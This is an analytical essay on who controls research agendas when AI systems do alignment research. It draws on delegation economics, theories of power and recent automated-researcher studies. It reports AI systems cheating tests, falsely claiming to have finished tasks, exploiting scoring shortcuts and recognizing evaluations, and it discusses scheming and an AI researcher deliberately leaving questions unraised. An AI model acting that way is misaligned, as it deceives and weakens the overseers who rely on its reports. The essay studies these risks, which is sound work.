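A permission rule can overcome an agent's preference for another project, but it can't make the agent propose a project if the agent would rather propose nothing. Armstrong and Vickers assumed that every project is worth at least zero to the agent, since the agent would never propose one that was worth less. But a question whose answer could lead a company to retrain or shut down the agent might be worth less than zero to it. If A is worth −1 to the agent and the principal bars B, the agent will propose nothing, and the principal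 will get nothing.

The example also has room for only one project, whereas a research programme can pursue many questions at once. If the principal could fund both A and B, the agent in the original example would show both and get 8. It hides A because A would displace B. If A is still missing when there is money for both, displacement can't be the explanation.

### Formal and real authority

In the example, the principal has the right to refuse B, but the agent decides what happens. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". Legislatures, for example, hold most of the formal authority to govern, but according to Lupia and McCubbins (1994), many scholars think that most legislators have very little power. In the case of the U.S. Congress, these scholars point to the advantages of committees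 and bureaucrats.

According to Armstrong and Vickers' summary of Aghion and Tirole's article, a principal's best choice can be to give full decision-making power to an agent who may be better informed. The agent then has more reason to develop projects and gather information about them, which can outweigh the principal's loss of control over which project goes ahead.

Armstrong and Vickers found something similar when the agent had to put in its own effort to search for projects. A stricter permission rule makes the agent less willing to hold out for a good project, and can make it search less hard. The principal may therefore do best to permit some projects that harm the principal's own interests, as a reward for searching. If the agent doesn't mind delay, however, the permission rule doesn't affect how hard it searches, provided it is willing to search at all.

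The argument about effort is weaker for AI researchers. A human scientist who expects a manager to reject her ideas may stop looking for them. The cost of an AI researcher's search falls mainly on the company that pays for the computing power, and that company can order more searching. The argument about information still applies, because a principal who knows less than the AI researcher may choose worse questions.

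In most earlier models of delegation, a tradition that Bengt Holmström began, both parties know every possible action, but only the agent knows the circumstances that determine which is best. Holmström found that an agent whose preferences are closer to the principal's should have more discretion, although later work found exceptions. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) extends this tradition to a principal who has no idea how likely each circumstance is and whose agent always wants a higher action than the principal does. The best rule leaves a gap between a default action and a range of higher actions, and it chooses the permitted range partly at random. Such rules can limit how far a biased agent goes beyond what the principal wants, but they don't help with an option that the agent hasn't disclosed.

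### Letting the agent show several projects

The principal could ask to see more than one project. If the principal knew that the agent had two, demanding both and picking the better one would solve the problem. Armstrong and Vickers pointed out that such a demand won't work when the number of projects is uncertain, or when the agent can make up extra ones.

*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) shows how much a principal can still gain from seeing several projects. The principal has no estimate of p, or of anything else about which projects are likely to be available, and so tries to limit regret, which is the difference between the value of the best available project and the value the principal gets. The best rule is the one with the smallest worst-case regret.

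Their simplest example uses payoffs between 0 and 1. One project gives the agent 1 and the principal 0.5, and another gives the agent 0 and the principal 1. If the agent can show only one project, the principal can't get the largest regret below 0.5. Approving the agent's favourite loses the principal 0.5 if the other project was available, and rejecting the favourite loses 0.5 if the other wasn't. If the agent can show both, the principal can toss a coin to choose between them, and approve the favourite half the time when the agent shows only that. The agent gets 0.5 on average either way, so it has no reason to hide the other project, and the principal's regret is 0.25 whether or not the other project was available.

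The same method improves on a simple ban in the example with A and B. Suppose the agent can show only one project and the principal approves B a third of the time. The agent then expects 2 from B, the same as from A, so it will show A whenever it can, assuming it settles ties in the principal's favour. If the agent can show both projects, the principal can do better still by approving B with probability 7/13 when the agent shows only B, and choosing A with probability 9/13 when the agent shows both.

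| Rule | Principal's average payoff if A is available | Principal's average payoff if only B is available | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow both projects | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Bar B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent shows one project, and the principal approves B a third of the time | 10 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Agent may show both, and the principal chooses at random with the odds above | 8.15 | 2.15 | 1.85 |

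Letting the agent show both projects lowers the largest regret only if the principal chooses between them at random. Otherwise the largest regret stays at 4, because an agent who knows that the principal will always pick A from a pair, but will accept B on its own, shows only B. Guo and Shmaya also proved that limiting the agent to two projects works as well for the principal as setting no limit.

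The drawback is that the principal must sometimes reject a good project, or choose the worse of two, at random. Armstrong and Vickers found it hard to imagine anyone committing to this in practice. They also noted that random approval doesn't raise the principal's average payoff if an agent can propose another project after a rejection. In the example, such an agent would propose B first and show A only if B was rejected. A principal who knew p would then do at least as well on average by either always allowing B or always barring it. A principal who wants to limit regret could still gain something from random choice, but second attempts would raise the largest regret under the last rule in the table from 1.85 to 3.23. AI researchers can usually submit another proposal within minutes, so a company that wanted the full benefit of the method would have to refuse second attempts.

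Guo and Shmaya assumed that the agent can hide projects but can't invent them. A language model can easily write hundreds of plausible research questions, so a long list is poor evidence that the model has left nothing out.

### Options the principal has never thought of

In all these examples, the principal at least knows that something like A might exist. But an unraised question may never have occurred to the principal, which economists call unawareness. A principal who is unaware of the question has no reason to bar B.

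*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a principal who offers a menu of contracts to an agent with private costs, which may be lower than the principal has ever imagined. An agent with such low costs could point out that they are possible, but the principal would then conclude that the agent's own costs are that low, and could offer less. In the outcome the paper studies, no agent therefore mentions this possibility, and those with unimagined costs take the contract meant for the lowest costs the principal knew about.

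Piermont (2023), in *Iterated Revelation*, looked for a way to get an expert to share what they know. In the paper's example, an investor relies on a broker and has never thought about exchange rates, which are equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Asset α is worth 4 to the investor if the rate is favourable and nothing otherwise. Asset β is worth 6 if the rate is unfavourable, and γ is worth 2 if it is favourable. The broker earns nothing from α, 2 from β and 4 from γ. An investor who knows only the average values chooses β, which gives the investor 3 on average and the broker 2. If the broker explained exchange rates, the investor would choose α for a favourable rate and β for an unfavourable one. The investor would then average 5 and the broker only 1, so the broker does not mention exchange rates.

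In Piermont's remedy, the investor promises to keep β unless the broker agrees to replace it. The broker can then explain exchange rates without risk. Among the contracts that leave the broker no worse off, the best for the investor is γ if the rate is favourable and β if it is unfavourable, which gives the investor 4 and the broker 3. (The contract printed in the paper at this point appears to be a slip, since it would give the investor only 2 on the paper's own figures.) The investor gets 1 less than full information would have given, but is still better off than before.

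One round may not be enough to get the broker to reveal everything. In a second example, the investor has never heard of β either, and starts with α, which gives the investor 2 and the broker nothing. The broker would get 1 by revealing everything, but 2 by mentioning only β. If the investor then makes the same promise about β and asks again, the broker will explain exchange rates too. Piermont proved that every scheme that gets the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to some series of such rounds, and that a cautious investor should propose the best contract in each round as if the expert had nothing left to reveal.

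He also pointed out that no scheme guarantees full disclosure when nobody can make such a promise. A politician drafting a law, for instance, could hardly give a scientific adviser a veto over later drafts. A company would have similar trouble letting an AI system that does its research veto changes to the research plan, because one purpose of the research is to find out whether AI systems deserve that kind of trust.

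Two of Piermont's assumptions fit research badly. The first is that the expert knows of every option the decision maker knows of. He found that when each knows of some options the other doesn't, in general no scheme is both efficient and proof against strategic silence. Human staff and an AI researcher are likely to be in that position. The second assumption, which all these models share, is that the agent knows what it is leaving out, so none of their remedies will produce a question that neither the staff nor the agent has thought of.

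Piermont also assumed that learning about new options doesn't change the value of the old ones, which excludes any idea that overturns what the decision maker already understands. This is reasonable in the broker's case, because β is worth 3 on average whether or not the investor has heard of exchange rates. But when a company learns that its model may recognize tests, its earlier refusal figures become weaker evidence, so it can't sensibly promise an AI researcher that it will keep relying on those figures until the researcher agrees to replace them.

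## Who chooses the questions when AI systems do alignment research?

In the best-documented projects of 2026, people chose the problem and the measure of success, and AI systems chose how to raise the score. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own research similarly. By these accounts, an AI system has much less control over the agenda than the agent in a model of project choice, who alone knows which projects exist. But the systems also choose what to read, which ideas to try and which situations to test, and any of these choices can keep a question from coming up.

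### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe one such project in detail in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The project ran through Anthropic's fellowship programme, and they wanted to know whether AI systems could train common faults out of other models. They picked ten faults, which they call alignment failures, because each had been widely studied and could plausibly appear in a deployed model. The list includes deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants).

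They also chose how to measure success. For each failure, they selected three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with automatic scoring, after reading roughly 25 test items and 25 model responses from each. A method's score on a benchmark is the share of the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect result that the method closes. For example, one small model started at 0.577 out of 1 on a hallucination benchmark. A method that raised this to 0.75 would close 0.173 of the 0.423 gap, or about 41%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

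Five AI researchers, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They received a briefing on the behaviour to fix, the benchmarks that counted and the model's current scores. They could retrain the model, alter its internal activations or change how it generates text, and they could build their own training data. They could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

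The best methods covered between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

Chen and colleagues limited which failures could be on the list by pairing a failure with a model only if the model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every benchmark, partly because a model that seldom fails leaves little to improve. This rule is sensible in an experiment about repairing models, but it excludes a failure that appears in one test response out of a thousand, however serious it is. They acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one, which leaves the AI researchers with nothing to optimize. One remedy they suggest is to train a model to forecast new failures from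 those of earlier generations. That model could also identify which possible failures to evaluate first, which would give an AI system a part in setting the agenda.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the AI researchers' methods. The AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and they took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

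The comparison favoured the AI researchers. They could see their scores and try again, and their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as direct.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the AI researchers chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current AI researchers may not need guidance from experienced people. This conclusion applies only to methods, because a "research direction" in this experiment was a way of raising a score the team had already defined. Neither the 28 people nor the AI researchers were asked to say which failures mattered most.

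In another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the team wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The version with the longer title describes fixes as judged by benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, rather than by open-ended human judgement. This description is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks.

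### One problem and one measure

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine AI systems working as researchers a single problem. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered". If the weak teacher scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with perfect training data, a method that gets the strong model to 75 has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, or 0.75 of the gap.

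Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The AI researchers recovered 0.97 after five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but produced no statistically significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model.

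Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems do not. So people chose the question, but partly because AI researchers could work on it. Wen and colleagues defend this division of labour by arguing that working on well-specified problems takes people's time away from vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. Delegation could broaden the agenda if people spend the time they save on that work. But the costs encourage a narrower agenda. In the project on ten failures, an hour of work cost roughly $4 for an AI researcher and $150 for a human one, so a question that already has a benchmark is much cheaper to pursue than one that doesn't.

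People who set the measure can miss questions too. On the mathematics data, one AI researcher noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Wen and colleagues report that none of them had predicted this or the other shortcuts the AI researchers found. The team could catch the shortcuts because the AI researchers had used them.

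Wen and colleagues also had to keep the AI researchers from all doing the same thing. The group made faster progress when each one started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, the AI researchers soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still did almost three times as well as the human baseline. This may not conflict with the finding that human directions made no difference to work on the ten failures, because those directions were specific ideas, and Wen and colleagues also got poor results when they had Claude write specific ideas in advance.

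The AI researchers working on the ten failures also converged. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the breadth of ideas and the scores, so convergence may do little harm when the aim is a higher score, but it is a greater problem for finding out what nobody has tested.

### What the companies say

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities", and that people also choose which findings to follow up and decide on scaling, pausing and deployment. It also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

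OpenAI sorted the text that its coding systems produced by type of work, using a scheme from the research organization Epoch AI that separates deciding what to work on from designing, building and running experiments. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is weak evidence about the systems' influence, because a recommendation to drop a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, but those interventions might have changed the question or just fixed a bug.

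Anthropic makes a similar claim about itself. According to The Decoder, it has described three possible futures and places itself in the one where AI makes research more efficient while people keep control of the research's direction. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. If people spend more of their time checking AI output, delegation may free less time for choosing questions than Wen and colleagues hope.

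These are the companies' own accounts, and they mostly concern who has the final say, which Aghion and Tirole called formal authority. A head of research who picks three projects from a list of ten has set the priorities, even if an AI system wrote the list. To learn who has real authority over the agenda, an outsider would need to know who or what proposed those ten projects.

### From setting directions to judging results

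This division of labour may not last. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an early and a later stage of automation.

In the early stage, people set the targets and broad directions. AI systems do fairly open-ended work within them, such as improving a model's score on an alignment measure, building test environments and monitoring other models for misbehaviour. People then combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, judging whether the results will hold outside the experiments and whether the experiments were broad enough. Both Anthropic projects belong mainly to this stage.

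In the later stage, AI systems invent new measures and approaches, propose directions within them, and increasingly write the overall safety assessment. People still steer at a high level and decide who gets resources, but Bowkis and colleagues compare their role to that of a funding body evaluating the outputs of a research grant. A funding body can find mistakes in the reports it receives, but it learns much less about the projects its grant holders considered and never mentioned, like the competition authority that sees only the merger a firm proposes.

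Bowkis and colleagues divide tasks by how easily people can check them. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks lack them. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among these, since it requires judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. People are therefore likely to make mistakes in choosing questions at either stage, and at the later stage they would also be judging a list that someone else had drawn up.

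### Where a question can drop out

In the project on ten failures, the work on deception began when Chen and colleagues defined it as a model, under pressure, stating something it privately knows to be false. This definition excludes a model that makes only true statements but withholds the one fact a user needs, as well as a model that lies without any pressure. People set these limits, and anyone who reads the paper can dispute them, but in the later stage an AI researcher might set them.

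The next choice was the measure. The score for deception came from three parts of one test suite, MASK, and the team checked the result with a separate benchmark. A question that fits the definition can still drop out here if no benchmark covers it. For instance, a model might start lying about its progress only after several days on a difficult job. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that harder failures may appear only during work of that length. Bowkis and colleagues add that once AI researchers devise their own measures, a flaw in one will spread to all the research that optimizes against it. A gap in the measure would spread the same way.

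AI systems made most of the choices from that point on. Four copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, surveyed the literature, and the AI researchers used the survey and their own searches to list possible methods. An idea could be left off the list because the survey omitted it or because none of the AI researchers thought of it. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from the work on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They ran each condition only once, but the difference suggests that the survey affected what the AI researchers tried. For deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The humans and the AI researchers may have arrived at the same approach because it works, or because they drew on the same literature.

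A safety team also needs hypotheses about why a score has improved. One is that the model has learned to recognize tests, which nobody considered in the earlier example of the 1,000 requests. Chen and colleagues considered it in their work on larger models, where they rejected any method that made a model more aware of being evaluated. Without that rule, a method could have raised the score by teaching the model to behave well only when it was being tested.

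After listing the possibilities, each AI researcher ranked a few and wrote up its top choice before running it. Together they tried 163 methods for deception. An idea that always came second on these lists would have no write-up or result. The 30-minute limit on training also excluded anything slow, a general bias like the one-day rule in the earlier example.

The last choices determined what readers saw. A leaderboard ranked the methods, and the team reported one for each failure. To guard against one kind of omission, Chen and colleagues had an AI system compare each method's description with its code and reject the method if the description left out a detail needed to repeat the run. This check is possible because the code contains every step of the method, but there is no such record of every question the project could have asked.

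A larger programme would produce far more results than a principal could read. An AI system could pick out the few papers that matter most, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the principal would then have to trust its judgement. The system could leave a question out of its summary even though somebody had asked and answered it.

### Choices inside small tasks

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even tasks that look well defined contain many judgement calls. Their example is automated red teaming, in which an AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. The system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation, how to interpret what happens and how to present the results. The first of these decisions is a choice of question, though a principal who asks for 200 test conversations may think of the job as technical.

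Chen and colleagues checked their results with this kind of testing. A program called Petri had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent new scenarios, hold conversations with the repaired model and grade its behaviour. People specified which failure to look for, and the AI system chose the settings. Suppose it invented 50 scenarios about deception, all involving customers, and none in which a model reports to its developer on its own work. The transcripts and grades could all be correct, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the model lies to developers.

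Sample size can have a similar effect. To check that a repair had not damaged a model's other abilities, Chen and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks, including 200 prompts that measured how well it followed instructions. They kept the samples small so that the tests would take only minutes, which meant that a method failed only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, including deception, but every method passed. The team published these figures and explained that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that abilities are unchanged. If an AI system had chosen the sample size and reported only that the methods passed, the principal would have had no reason to ask about a smaller loss.

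## Does a concept made for city politics fit research done by AI?

Bachrach and Baratz developed the idea of a nondecision for town councils and city governments. A company that delegates safety research is enough like a council for the idea to be useful there. But their definition of power does not fit an AI researcher. Their method also relied on someone having a grievance, and some unraised questions have no such person.

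### What carries over

A town council votes on the petitions that reach it, and a company uses the evidence and doubts that reach its managers to decide whether to release a model. In both places, rules keep some issues from reaching the people who decide, even though the rules don't refer to those issues. Examples are Springdale's tradition of unanimous votes and the 30-minute limit on training in the project on ten alignment failures.

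The smoke in Gary continued while nobody complained, and an AI release likewise goes ahead on schedule if nobody doubts a safety test. A company can require evidence of safety before any release, and Bowkis and colleagues assume a rule like this, under which the company deploys a new AI system only if the overall safety assessment is good enough. But a question that nobody raises doesn't lower the assessment, so the system may pass anyway. In the programme they describe, the new system then helps to assess its successor, and the same gap could carry over into that assessment.

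### Power without a threat

In the 1963 article, A has power over B only if B gives way for fear of a sanction. Bachrach and Baratz illustrate this with a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt or be shot. If the man halts because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, the sentry has not exercised power, since the man would have halted without the threat. A company that approves an AI researcher's plan does not fear that the AI will punish it for refusing. Under the article's definition, the threatened person must also know what is expected and understand the alternatives, so a principal who has never thought of a question cannot give in to a demand to leave it alone.

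If anyone can make threats here, the company can, because it can retrain the AI researcher or shut it down. The AI researcher would then be in the same position as Springdale's school administrators. But the administrators' silence spared Springdale's leaders an unwelcome demand, whereas the AI researcher's silence would deprive the company of information it was paying for.

A nondecision can occur without a threat, because dominant values or accepted rules can be enough to keep an issue from coming up. We can therefore say that a research programme produced a nondecision without claiming that anyone in it had power over anyone else.

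Authority is a closer match than power. A manager who approves a list of 20 tests without asking why it contains those 20 probably assumes that the AI researcher could give good reasons. Bachrach and Baratz call authority "false" when the person who complies believes such reasons exist but they don't. False authority describes misplaced trust in a research plan, but the manager at least knows that somebody asked for approval.

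In manipulation, A disguises the demand, and B is "totally unaware that something is being demanded of him". Manipulation fits deliberate omission well. Suppose an AI researcher left out the question of whether a model recognizes tests, so that the company would not think to ask it. The company would then act on the AI researcher's preference without knowing that the researcher had one.

However, the article's text says that manipulation involves a conflict of values, while its summary table says it does not. The table describes a hypothetical Southern town where white residents obey a court's desegregation order. Officials fear prosecution, moderates accept either the court's reasoning or its procedures, and others follow people they respect. The "masses" conform with little or no awareness that there is an issue. The table lists them under manipulation, although nobody in the example disguises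 anything.

The masses in the table resemble staff and AI researchers who run the usual tests because everybody else does. Calling that manipulation seems a stretch because there is no manipulator, and "mobilization of bias" is the better term. Even deliberate omission doesn't fully count as manipulation, because the article treats manipulation as a kind of force that leaves the victim no choice. A company with an incomplete research plan still chooses whether to release the model, but without knowing about a question that might have changed its decision.

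### Questions that nobody holds

Springdale's school administrators knew what they wanted, and an outsider who gained their trust could find out. An engineer who privately doubts a company's safety tests is in a similar position. But if the doubt has never occurred to anyone, there is no grievance to discover, and under the 1970 instructions the investigator would have to drop the claim.

Lukes's third dimension of power was meant to cover people who have no complaint. It relies on claims about their "real interests", which critics attacked as unempirical or arrogantly paternalist, as he recalls in his dialogue with the political theorist Clarissa Hayward. Such claims are less troublesome when they concern a principal. A company that pays for research into whether its model is safe has already said what it wants to know. Anyone who notices a question the research left out can ask the company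 whether it would have wanted an answer before the release. What Gary's residents would have wanted was harder to establish, since cleaner air might have meant fewer jobs for them.

This test is limited because somebody has to think of the question first, and because a company in a hurry may reply that it would not have wanted to know the answer. Users might still have wanted an answer, but then the dispute is about whose interests the research should serve.

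### Omission without intent

Many omissions from a research agenda will happen without anyone deciding on them. A benchmark may leave something out, other researchers may adopt the benchmark because it makes their results comparable, and AI systems may later spend thousands of hours raising scores on it. In *Nobody to Shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes agree that power can have unintended effects, but disagree about whether a constraint counts as power when no identifiable person or group seems responsible for it.

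Lukes attributes power only to agents who could have acted otherwise, because one purpose of locating power is to hold someone responsible. He defines agency broadly enough to include unintended effects and failures to act. His example is the shortage of decent housing for poor and Black residents of American cities. A landlord who discriminates has power over them, and so does an official who could help but doesn't see a problem. But if the shortage results from many people independently pursuing their own interests, Lukes calls the cause structural rather than an exercise of power.

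Hayward objects that people created these structures and can change them. From the 1930s, a federal mortgage programme favoured white families who bought homes in segregated neighbourhoods. Up to the early 1960s, less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. The officials who ran it had power in Lukes's sense. But the programme also gave white homeowners a financial interest in keeping their suburbs exclusive, and that interest lasted after the programme stopped discriminating. Hayward would not blame a family for moving to the suburbs, but she follows the philosopher Iris Young in arguing that people who contribute to such an arrangement share a political responsibility to change it.

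A benchmark's history can resemble Hayward's example, with early choices shaping later work long after anyone remembers the reasons for them. Inside a company, though, somebody could usually have acted otherwise, such as the manager who set the time limit or the head of research who could have paid for broader tests. Lukes would therefore count many unintended omissions as exercises of power by people. He also warns that powerful people may escape responsibility by blaming "the system". After Hurricane Katrina, federal officials cited constitutional limits on sending troops to New Orleans, while a sheriff in Michigan ignored his governor's plea to wait for a formal request for help. A company that blamed its AI researcher for not thinking of a question would be making a similar excuse.

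An AI researcher could itself have power over the research agenda. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already exercise power over their users. By this standard, an AI researcher that works through a fixed list of benchmarks has little power over the agenda, because whoever wrote the list controls it. An AI researcher that writes the list itself, faster than anyone can review it, more plausibly has power over the agenda.

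Lazar says that a system can meet this standard without being a moral agent. This is awkward for Lukes, who defines the powerful as those we can hold responsible. If nobody can sensibly blame an AI that does research, Lukes would presumably assign the power to the people who deployed it.

For a principal looking for missing questions, the choice of word matters less than the kind of evidence needed. Lukes says that a constraint can deserve attention even if it doesn't count as power. It seems best to use "nondecision" for the outcome, whether or not anyone intended it, and "power" only where some person or system could have acted otherwise. This usage keeps Debnam's distinction between covert control and general bias, and it avoids accusing an AI researcher of hiding something when the cause was a time limit.

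### Earlier uses in writing on AI

Other writers have applied the faces of power to AI, though not to research agendas. Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, propose a fourth face, in which institutions use AI forecasts to shape events before anyone reaches a decision. One example is software that determines which cases reach the top of an investigator's queue. This looks much like the second face, although Tumin and Edelmann emphasize prediction and speed. Bahrami (2025) uses Lukes's three faces to discuss how influential groups might use AI to spread narratives that make their position seem natural.

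*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) locates agenda-setting power in the planning stage of an AI project, when people decide whether an algorithmic model is the right approach. It describes power held by the people and organizations that control resources, not by an AI system that proposes questions.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) mathematically models an AI that can only offer advice, and a supplement relates the model to the classical faces of power. In each round, the person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The AI's messages can raise that probability, much as a driver who gets good directions for a year may stop checking the route. In one example, an AI rewarded for approval does best by never building reliance when sessions last 15 rounds, but by building it when they last 16.

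In this model, a message can increase reliance even when it recommends what the person would have done anyway, so someone who inspected each message for its immediate effect on behaviour would find nothing wrong. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, as a principal does with a research report. But research has a similar problem, because every report can pass inspection while the principal's overall view becomes less accurate.

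### Correct results and a wrong assessment

This problem is the best reason to keep the concept. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish errors in individual research outputs from errors in combining them. They imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, together they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

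The effect can be large, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a company initially sees a 20% chance that the system is scheming. A system that isn't scheming would pass all ten studies, while a scheming one would pass each with probability one half. If the studies are independent, ten passes reduce the estimate to about 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory shared by the studies is wrong, in which case a scheming system would pass every study. The same ten passes then leave the estimate at about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times higher. However many more studies based on that theory the system passed, the estimate would stay above 2.4%.

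Bowkis and colleagues expect connections like this to be common, because AI researchers share weights and training data, human reviewers share biases, and papers share methods. The connections can be hard to find, since a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. None of this requires sabotage, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside for their argument.

Their argument is about uncertainty in existing papers, and applying it to questions nobody has raised takes a further step. In the example, if nobody has asked whether the shared theory is right, the person combining the papers will probably ignore the 10% chance that it is wrong and report 0.02%. Here the unraised question hides a correlation. But ten papers could also rest on separate, sound assumptions and all study short conversations, while the system misbehaves only during jobs that last several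 days. Even a perfect account of how the papers depend on one another would not reveal that they had all missed the longer jobs.

The second case is about judging whether the research is broad enough. Bowkis and colleagues mention this judgement in a footnote, as part of steering a body of research, which they call another important, hard-to-supervise task. Their detailed argument is about two other tasks, choosing what to measure and combining correlated evidence.

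Some of the remedies they discuss would also leave the gap in place. One is to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. Another is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score these by how well a separate system can predict the original conclusions from them. A condensed set could get a perfect score and still omit everything the original research omitted.

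In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such gaps. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research may not get the same chance, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This differs from the situation in Gary, where residents could see the smoke while their city did nothing.

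A software tester could call this incomplete coverage without using a theory from political science. That term describes the gap accurately but doesn't explain its cause. Bachrach and Baratz looked for the rules and expectations that keep issues off the agenda, and these can exclude the same kind of question repeatedly. If a 30-minute limit keeps slow experiments out of one project, it will keep them out of the next, even if someone adds the missing tests to the first.

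## Why would an AI researcher leave a question unraised?

People wrote the 30-minute limit on training, so anyone who suspects that it excludes questions can look it up and change it. Other causes of omission, which lie in how developers train and run AI researchers, are harder to find. Training rewards a model for answers that people approve of and for results that a program can score. Developers then run many copies of the same model, which tend to overlook the same things. An AI researcher can leave out a question for these reasons without intending to, though it might also do so on purpose.

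### Training on approval

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People grade answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. When the answer is a research plan, graders can see the questions it contains but have to think of the missing ones themselves. A serious gap therefore lowers the grade only if the grader notices it. Including an unfamiliar question may also lower the grade if the question seems odd or would delay the work.

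Bowkis and colleagues make a similar argument about errors. Training on human feedback makes AI research look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain will resemble those that people miss, and more training could make them harder to spot. Missing questions are even harder to spot, because a reviewer can consider an AI researcher's claim that a plan needs a test of longer jobs but has no similar way to check a claim that nothing is missing. The reviewer may reward that claim anyway.

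In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith imagines a developer who asks an AI system to help plan the development of much more capable AI. The system's reply caters to the developer's flawed ideas about AI capabilities, and the plan fails. A plan for safety research from a sycophantic AI would likewise leave out whatever the person who asked for it had overlooked.

The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Both behaviors make failure look like success. But leaving a question unraised is a different kind of failure, and it is harder to catch.

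However, some evidence suggests that graders often like unfamiliar ideas. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked specialists in language processing to review research ideas from people and from a language model. The model's ideas scored 0.94 points higher for novelty and 0.73 points higher for excitement, averaged by reviewer. Training on grades like these might encourage a model to raise unusual questions. But these reviewers had nothing to lose from an unusual idea, whereas an unusual safety question might delay a grader's own product. The reviewers also scored each idea separately, so the scores don't show how wide a range of questions the model could produce.

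Developers can also reward good questions directly. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trains models to ask better questions about research papers. In its blind comparison, the best questions by human peer reviewers scored highest and those by Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, scored lowest. Some models relied too heavily on a paper's first page, which would make them miss problems that only appear later. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did this much less. The scores measured the effort, evidence and grounding in each question, so a model could get full marks for every question it asked without asking about the paper's main weakness.

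Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to reduce sycophancy, because sycophancy also spoils research on making AI more capable. This pressure should work best on mistakes that people notice before they do harm, but a gap in a safety plan may go unnoticed until it does harm. Carlsmith also warns that solutions from other fields could arrive too late for alignment research.

### Questions that a number can answer

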